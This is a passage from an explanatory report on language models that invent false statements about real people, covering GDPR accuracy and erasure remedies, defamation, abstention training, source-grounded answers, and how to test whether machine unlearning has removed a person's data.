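noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI makes the important decisions in the United States and its Dublin office mainly does sales. The case went to Ireland anyway. Cross-Border Data Forum explains the general rule: once a company has an establishment in one EU country, that country's authority takes the lead, and other authorities should pass on proceedings about continuing infringements. The last entry on noyb's page for the case, from 30 June 2025, records an update from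 the Irish authority in its new role. In late November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, the case was still pending.

noyb's complaint about a wrong date of birth is older still. OpenAI replied in that case that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, its list of cases, still showed it as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after noyb had filed it.

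### Whether an invented statement is personal data

The accuracy rule protects Holmen only if the story about him is personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks treat this as the harder question, which many lawyers skip, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP. They say it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual.

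Holmen should win on that test, because he asked a factual question and the reply included a date, a place and a prison sentence. The same murders would look like fiction if a user had asked for a thriller with a villain called Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

The law's wording supports treating false statements about a person as personal data. The definition doesn't require the information to be true, and the duty to correct inaccurate personal data would make little sense if false information didn't count.

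A company could still argue that Varnholt's fine refers to nobody in particular, as Binns and Edwards accept may be true of the sentence "Mia Müller has lied". But anyone reading the answer would take the fine to be about Varnholt, because the patient typed her full name and the answer placed the fine beside her real clinic and insolvency. Even the Hamburg authority accepts requests about a system's output.

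The test of appearance can also fail, because it depends on context that is lost when someone copies a single sentence. A user could paste one line of the thriller into an email, where it would look like a factual report.

### Erasure, correction or defamation

An erasure request would cover the saved conversation in which the model made up the fraud fine, but not later conversations, in which it may make up the same fine or a different offence.

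The right to have inaccurate data corrected is a better fit, since Varnholt objects to the statement being false. It doesn't require her to show that the data came from any document. But to make a model output that Varnholt has no convictions, the company would have to collect and verify more information about her than it had before. She would probably prefer the model to answer that it has no information on the subject, which also corrects the error and needs no new data.

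How much a company must do depends on what "every reasonable step" means for a language model, which the Holmen case could help settle. Adding web search may count as one. A general warning under the chat box shouldn't count for much, because it leaves the false statement in place.

Binns and Edwards consider defamation law a possible but poor remedy. It differs between countries, and it focuses on compensation for past harm, while the victim mainly wants the model to stop. A claimant under English law doesn't have to prove that the publisher meant to defame anyone, but under American law intention matters, and it is hard to attribute intention to a program.

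It is unclear whether an AI company counts as a publisher. An English judge held in 2009 that Google wasn't the publisher of automatically generated search snippets, even after a complaint. The Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher of blog posts it hosted once it had notice of them. Binns and Edwards doubt that the older reasoning still holds, because companies deliberately design and tune what their algorithms produce. The laws that shield online platforms from liability for their users' posts probably don't protect AI companies, since the model, not the user, produces the statement.

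Holmen would have a further problem with a defamation claim, because defamation protects a person's reputation in the eyes of others and he asked the question himself. His complaint describes the harm that would follow if the story reached his community, but doesn't claim that it has.

The situation changes once someone else publishes what the model made up. A website quoted Binns on whether an AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films, and described him as a professor at Cambridge. He works at Oxford and had never heard of the site. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. He could try to sue the website, but its owners would be hard to find, and winning wouldn't stop a chatbot from producing the quotation again.

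Varnholt's best starting point is the accuracy rule, along with an erasure request for the stored conversations. A defamation claim becomes worth considering if a patient cancels an appointment because of the model's answer.

### Training the model to abstain

The most general remedy is to train models to decline when they have no reliable information about a person. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes using the scoring rule in training as well as in tests. A correct answer earns one point, admitting uncertainty earns zero, and an error earns a negative score. In reinforcement learning, this score would be the reward.

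Unlearning needs a request and a forget set for each person. Abstention training, which teaches a model to say when it doesn't know something, needs neither, so it could protect Varnholt before she has heard about the fine. It would also help Haldersee, because the model would say "I have no information" about other people too, and that answer would no longer stand out.

A single threshold for all questions would be a mistake, because a made-up criminal conviction can end a career while a wrong birthday is a nuisance. Kalai and colleagues consider it generally impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, because the harm varies with the application and the users. But a developer could surely single out claims that a named person has committed a crime. With a threshold of 0.99, the model would lose 99 points for an error on such a claim.

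The method works only as well as the model's estimate of its own reliability. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A half-familiar name could also distort the estimate. A strict threshold blocks some correct answers, since a model that is 80% likely to be right about a local politician would have to decline under a threshold of 0.9.

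Abstention can also be part of unlearning. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes work by Tan and colleagues, who found that forceful unlearning makes a model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it replace what it lost with new fabrications. So they built a fallback such as "I'm not sure" into the training objective. For a partial request like Haldersee's, a fallback limited to his criminal record seems safer than turning down the "known" signal for his name, which would probably also stop the model from describing his practice.

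### Answering only from sources

A chatbot could instead answer questions about private people only from pages it has just fetched. The Holmen case offers some evidence that this could help. heise online reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the murder story about Holmen, and that noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's web access. But the evidence covers only one question about one man, and OpenAI had also changed its models, which may explain the improvement.

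The rule has to apply to each claim, not just to the person, because a page about Varnholt's clinic doesn't support a sentence about a fine. The system therefore has to check each claim against the pages.

The operator would also have to decide who counts as private. It could mostly avoid that decision by requiring a source for any claim about a crime, an illness or a debt, whoever the person is. Users would lose little, because they should want a source for such a claim anyway.

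Sources don't prevent every false accusation. heise online describes a journalist who had reported from the courts for years and was called a criminal by a chatbot that confused him with the cases he wrote about. His name appears next to those crimes on many pages. A program that only checks whether the name and the offence occur together would approve the accusation, so the check has to establish who did what.

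### Editing a single fact

An engineer might try to change the one association that produces the made-up detail. This is hard even with a real fact. Nolte and colleagues edited a model's answer for the US president's surname, but the edit failed when they reworded the question.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses invented passages to find which parts of a model to edit. The method generates several answers, compares them with trusted evidence, and marks the passages that the evidence doesn't support. It then traces those passages to a small set of pathways inside the model and edits the pathways, with a constraint meant to protect the model's other abilities. The researchers tested it on TOFU and on benchmarks for copyrighted text, hazardous knowledge and unsafe answers.

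This could work for an error that a model repeats because it has wrongly memorised something. It looks less suited to errors like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, where there may be no single wrong date to remove. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* notes that missing knowledge may call for correction. The need for trusted evidence is another obstacle for private people. No document states that Varnholt has never committed fraud, so the method could mark the fine as unsupported but would have nothing to put in its place.

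Fine-tuning on the correct facts, as noyb requests for Holmen, would give the model a true answer to replace the invented one. But Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. The company would also have to choose which facts to teach. If it trains the model to answer that Holmen has never killed anyone, a user who asks about theft may still get an invented conviction. Every answer about him would also come from a model trained to connect his name with murder.

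## Testing whether a person has been forgotten

A company that has trained its chatbot to forget Corvin Haldersee's drink-driving conviction needs an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks that the changed model must pass before it replaces the old one. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict rule in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The engineers list every route by which the conviction could come out, such as the weights, the search index and stored answers. They decide in advance how much may leak on each route, how much usefulness the model may lose, and how far its other answers may change. The model passes only if it stays within these limits on every route, under every kind of questioning and on every test date. If a test is missing, the claim that the model has forgotten the conviction is unsupported, and the engineers can't drop a route because it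 failed.

### Measuring the model before any change

The test has to start before the training. If the original model could never report Haldersee's conviction, its failure to do so afterwards doesn't show that the training worked.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a dataset and measure for this first step. It uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covers 243 properties of people, such as occupation, blood type and "convicted of". Each property has sentence templates with gaps for the name and the value, and 100 false values taken from other people.

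WikiMem doesn't ask the model questions. It measures how probable a complete sentence is under the model, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which adds up minus the logarithm of each token's probability. A lower NLL means a more probable sentence. The score for a person h and a value v is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α · average over h̃ of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and each h̃ is a scrambled form of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much more probable the sentence becomes with the person's name in it. The rest subtracts the effect of a similar-looking name, since a name alone can suggest a nationality or native language.

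Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the two NLL(h₀, v) terms cancel. The score is then simply the average NLL with scrambled names minus the NLL with the real name. These invented figures for "Corvin Haldersee was convicted of …" show how it works:

| Offence | NLL with his name | Average NLL with scrambled names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Fraud | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
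| Burglary | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |

Fraud is the most probable ending, but it is almost as probable after any similar name. Only drink-driving becomes much more probable after the real name, by a factor of about 20 (e³). WikiMem counts a fact as memorised if the true value scores highest among the candidates. It also computes a strength, which is the number of standard deviations by which the true value's lead over the best false value differs from the average lead.

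Staufer ran this test on 15 open models and 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It covered five facts about each person (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship), each phrased in 11 ways. With LLaMA 3.1-8B, the memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known people. Larger models didn't always memorise more facts, but they memorised facts more strongly. Mistral-Small-24B had memorised none of the five facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, perhaps because its developers had filtered or deduplicated its training text.

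These strict rates count a fact as memorised only if the true value comes first in every phrasing. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any one phrasing succeeded, the rate for well-known people with LLaMA 3.1-8B rose above 80%. The lenient count suits erasure better, because Haldersee's client needs only one question that works, but it also includes lucky guesses. A model that ranked the 101 candidates at random would put the true one first about 1% of the time in a single phrasing, and at least once in 11 independent phrasings about 10% of the time. Engineers who use the lenient count should run it on invented names too.

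Haldersee isn't in Wikidata, and the experiment didn't include convictions, so the company would have to take the true value from his request and write the false ones itself. It would have to do this in the languages its users speak, not only in English, which WikiMem uses. If neither this measure nor plain questions reveal the conviction, the company can record the result and leave the weights unchanged, which avoids the side effects of unlearning for other people.

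### Asking the changed model

Next, the engineers put ordinary questions to the original and the changed model. For Haldersee these would include:

- "Was Corvin Haldersee convicted in 2009?"
- "Has the tenancy lawyer on Harbour Street ever been in court himself?"
- "Which Lünsand lawyer was fined for drink-driving?"
- yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about several offences
- the same questions in German and other languages
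- conversations that begin with his tenancy work and reach 2009 after a few turns

A yes-or-no test needs some questions whose correct answer is no, because a model that says yes to everything would otherwise seem to remember every fact. Sun, Manakul and colleagues used 23 questions whose correct answer was yes and 522 whose correct answer was no.

Questions that give a fact and ask for the person also matter. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that a model could fail to give a person's attribute and still name the person when given the attribute. The researchers tried several ways to retrieve each fact, and on average at least one recovered gender in 100% of cases and nationality in 83%, but an ID number in only 31%. Many people share a gender or a nationality, so training on people whose data is retained keeps those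 answers available.

A correct answer therefore isn't always a leak. In that test, 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so a model could often be right by answering "none". Drink-driving is a common offence, so a model might guess that too. The engineers can check for guessing by asking the same questions about invented lawyers such as Torvald Essenbeck. If the model answers "drink-driving" for 2% of the invented lawyers and 2% of the time for Haldersee, it is guessing, which is a different fault from leaking. The comparison also shows whether its answers about Haldersee are unusual in other ways, such as being very short. Since his request is partial, the engineers should ask the same questions about real lawyers too.

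Each language needs its own test because unlearning in one doesn't necessarily carry over to others (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, *FAME*, 2025). Their benchmark contains 1,000 invented actors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, with 20 facts about each actor. One version removes only some of a person's facts, such as a phone number, and keeps the rest, which is close to what Haldersee wants. All five are major languages, though, and the earlier work they cite found the risk of incomplete transfer in less dominant ones.

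There is less evidence on long conversations, but *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports that one earlier exchange was enough to undo a method. A test made up of single questions could therefore miss a serious failure. Models can also fail on mixed questions. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) describe an experiment that combined a question about forgotten material with one about retained material. The models either declined both or answered both.

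The engineers also have to read everything the model writes before its answer. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci instructed a reasoning model to forget Stephen King. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, the model replied that it had no information about the author, but it had named him in its reasoning.

### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the engineers ask 300 independent questions and the model never reveals the conviction. If its true leak rate were p, the chance of 300 clean answers would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

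p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test therefore rules out leak rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, which it can't rule out, 100,000 questions about the person would produce about 1,000 leaks.

The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean answers. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 clean answers. If one of the 300 answers leaks information, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

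Whether a 1% leak rate is acceptable depends partly on how often people ask. If 200 people a year ask about Haldersee's past, about two of them will receive the leaked information, and one of those two could be a prospective employer.

The calculation assumes independent questions, but thirty rewordings each of ten questions aren't 300 independent questions. If all the rewordings of a question succeeded or failed together, the test would count as only ten questions, and the upper limit would be 26%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of questions in the test, so a company that never asked in Polish can't apply it to answers in Polish.

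Since the company has the weights, it can also read the model's probabilities directly, as WikiMem does. If "drink-driving" has a 0.2% chance of appearing in reply to a certain question, engineers who ask that question 300 times have a 55% chance of never seeing it, whereas a single calculation will reveal it. Calculating probabilities works only for the exact wordings that the engineers think of, so they need both kinds of test.

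### Neighbours, documents and memory

A model should fail the test if it has forgotten Haldersee but can no longer describe Lünsand. Bushipaka and colleagues separate direct neighbours, such as the person's city of birth, from indirect ones, such as other people in the same profession. They add that unlearning can affect questions with similar wording, so removing one person's date of birth may damage the answer about someone else's. Their experiments suggest that protecting only one kind of neighbour gives worse results than protecting several.

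Making a model forget a person can also damage its knowledge of things directly connected to that person. Sun, Manakul and colleagues trained a model on passages about other people, replacing the names in them with those of the people to be forgotten, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The model then placed Wattenbach's birthplace, the German town of Rantzau, in New York State.

The engineers should ask the same neighbour questions before and after training. If they used two different sets of 300 questions and the model answered about 80% correctly, chance alone could produce a gap of six percentage points, enough to hide real damage.

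They then switch retrieval on and repeat the test, because erasure can fail in the weights but not the documents, or the reverse. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a medical question-answering system with a memory of 2,000 entries. Its developers removed 100 entries from the memory and also trained the model to forget them. Searches then returned none of them, but the system still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. It may have answered many of those from general medical knowledge, but it couldn't infer a conviction in Lünsand that way.

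Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can return deleted information by another route. In a second experiment from the survey, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original entries. The system's summaries of those entries remained, and worst-case leakage was 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries halved the leakage, and deleting everything derived from the entries reduced it to zero. A company testing Haldersee's removal should therefore check saved summaries and stored answers, and test again after it rebuilds its search index.

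### Why a low benchmark score isn't enough

The forget score on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, measures only how much of the correct wording appears in an answer. After training with PURGE, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci's model gave Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* as Stephen King's first novel. It also gave the wrong university for Cindy Crawford and changed the title of Marie Osmond's debut single from "Paper Roses" to "Paper Rosie". The wrong novel counts as complete forgetting because its title shares no word with the correct answer, *Carrie*. The wrong university counts as half remembered only because both names contain the word "University". An acceptance test should count the wrong novel and the wrong university as inventions, and should probably treat "Paper Rosie" as a leak.

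A method's success also depends on the benchmark. When the same researchers tested PURGE on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, it scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on a statistical test where a model never trained on those authors scores 1. The best method in their comparison scored about 10⁻⁶, so all of these models were easy to tell apart from one never trained on the invented authors.

Combined scores can also mislead. Xu, Du and colleagues cite a comparison on the TOFU benchmark in which leaving privacy out of the total score reversed the ranking of two methods.

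Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci acknowledge that they can't tell whether PURGE erases information or only makes it hard to retrieve. The difference matters in practice when the company changes the model again.

### Information that comes back

Companies often compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. If training moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.4 either way.

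Staufer found that 4-bit models linked people with facts about as firmly as full-precision models did, with a sharp drop only at 2 bits and below. Compression can therefore undo the unlearning without damaging what the model had learned before.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to the problem that compressing an unlearned model can restore forgotten material. It compared the results of compression with those of an earlier study, in which an unlearned model retained 10% of the forgotten material and no recovery attempt raised that to 20%. Compression brought back considerably more.

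Newer methods hold up better under compression, but not uniformly. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for forgotten news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, but lowered the score for forgotten books by 5.4 points. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of forgotten material at either 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful.

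Further training can have a similar effect. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it raised recall of faded personal data from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned the data. Recall did not rise in a model that had never learned it, and the effect was much weaker after deliberate unlearning with NPO.

The company should therefore run the acceptance test on the version its users receive, after any compression, and repeat it whenever it trains the model further. If it publishes the weights, other people will compress and train them, so the company can test only the likely cases beforehand.

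### Forgetting many people

RULE, PURGE and KARU started from a fresh copy of the model for each person, but a single copy of a real chatbot would have to forget everyone who requested erasure. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that existing methods for erasing personal data from models aren't yet suitable for large-scale use.

It also warns that erasure requests won't be random. In one of its examples, members of a romance authors' guild might coordinate their requests to a model trained on their novels. With personal data, people with old convictions or debts have more reason to request erasure than people who have won prizes. A model could therefore do well on average and still lose most of what it had learned about small-town court cases.

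Bushipaka and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 people at once from WPU, the dataset of lesser-known people. The training used 98 questions about those people and up to 1,801 about other subjects. Results were poor when they used equal numbers of the two kinds of question, which is a common practice. Training was more stable when they paired the questions about each person with questions about that person's neighbours.

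Some methods can remove only a limited number of people. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes one that works quickly and with little compute as long as the people to be removed don't outnumber the retained examples it uses in its calculations. Above that limit, it fails both to forget people and to keep the model useful.

The longest series of requests here comes from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*. They put 300 requests to a model one after another, each for a single made-up record containing personal, copyrighted or harmful content. To judge the result, they compared the model with a stand-in that they had never trained on those records:

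forget degree = max(0, 1 − |F / F_ref − 1|)

F combines three measures of how well the model reproduces the forgotten records, and F_ref is the same figure for the stand-in. If F_ref is 0.2, the model scores 0.5 whether its F is 0.3 or 0.1, so it loses points both for leaking the records and for reproducing them worse than the stand-in does. The researchers score retained records in the same way. Each pair of scores below is for Llama-3-8B and gives the forget degree first, then the score for retained records. The ideal for both is 1.

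| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | Exam questions (MMLU) after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4% |
| NPO with a safeguard for other material | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2% |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6% |
| Stand-in | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0% |

Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the sixtieth request. The model's final exam score was about what random guessing would give on four-option questions.

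FIT skips text that largely repeats earlier requests, because repeatedly removing the same common words damages the model. It still processes text with a short difference that matters, such as "My name is Bob" after "My name is Alice". It also chooses a harsher or gentler method for each request and changes only the quarter of the model's layers most involved. Choosing the method for each request matters most, as the scores after 300 requests fell to 0.14 and 0.07 without it.

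FIT did even better on the larger Qwen3-14B, with 0.89 and 0.78 after 300 requests. But that model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, was 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the stand-in. Users would notice a ten-point loss in a skill unrelated to the forgotten records.

Google has received an average of about 440 delisting requests a day since 2014, so 300 would arrive in less than a day, and each would concern a person rather than a single record. *ICCU* (2026) says updating a model for every request is impractical and suggests processing requests together in periodic rounds. The GDPR's one-month deadline would allow monthly rounds, with a filter blocking information about each person in the meantime. *ICCU* adds that a new round shouldn't undo earlier ones and that the order of requests shouldn't affect the result. The acceptance test for each round therefore has to include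 people from earlier rounds.

### What it costs and what has to be repeated

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci report that their PURGE experiments took about 350 hours in total on one H200 GPU. Their appendix shows training runs for 20 people, which averages 17.5 hours per person, but the total may well include the rival methods and all the testing, so this average isn't a reliable estimate of the time PURGE needs for each person.

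RULE gives a better idea of the computing time needed. It takes half an hour on four GPUs, or two GPU-hours, per person for a model with eight billion weights. Handling 440 people a day would keep about 37 GPUs running around the clock. If computing time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 3,700 GPUs, which a leading AI company could pay for. The damage that successive requests do to the model looks like a harder problem than the computing time.

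Testing also takes more work as the list grows, because every change to the model can bring back facts about anyone on the list. With 1.7 million people and 300 questions each, a full retest would take more than 500 million answers. The company could test a random sample instead. If it tests 300 people and finds no leaks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the people on the list have a leak that its questions would detect. That could still be as many as 17,000 people, so anyone who complains should still get an individual test.

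A new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the earlier unlearning. The company has to leave the listed documents out of the training text and then run the acceptance test, because the text may still include copies that nobody listed, such as the blog post about Haldersee. To run the test, the company must keep a record of what it tests for, and that record links Haldersee to his conviction. The record should contain as little as possible, and only the people who run the tests should have access to it.

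Sometimes a company has to reverse a removal. Haldersee might withdraw his request, or run for mayor, and a regulator might decide that voters should be able to find his conviction. A search engine can reverse a removal by deleting a row from a table. A company that has changed its model's weights can't undo one person's removal and keep the later ones, and going back to an older copy would restore the information about everyone who has asked since.

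An unlearning method can store its changes in separate add-ons that can be switched off. O³, which works this way, did nearly as well as FIT on Qwen3-14B after 300 requests (0.86 and 0.75). But *FIT to Forget* points out that such add-ons leave the original weights unchanged, so the information may still be in them. Switching off the add-ons would easily reverse the removal, so the method probably hasn't removed much.

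If someone withdraws an erasure request, it is simpler to leave the weights as they are and let the chatbot fetch the newspaper report again. This works only if the model can still use a document about something it has forgotten. A model trained to refuse questions about Haldersee by name might refuse even when given the report. The acceptance test should therefore include a few questions where the engineers supply the report and the correct answer is that he was fined for drink-driving.
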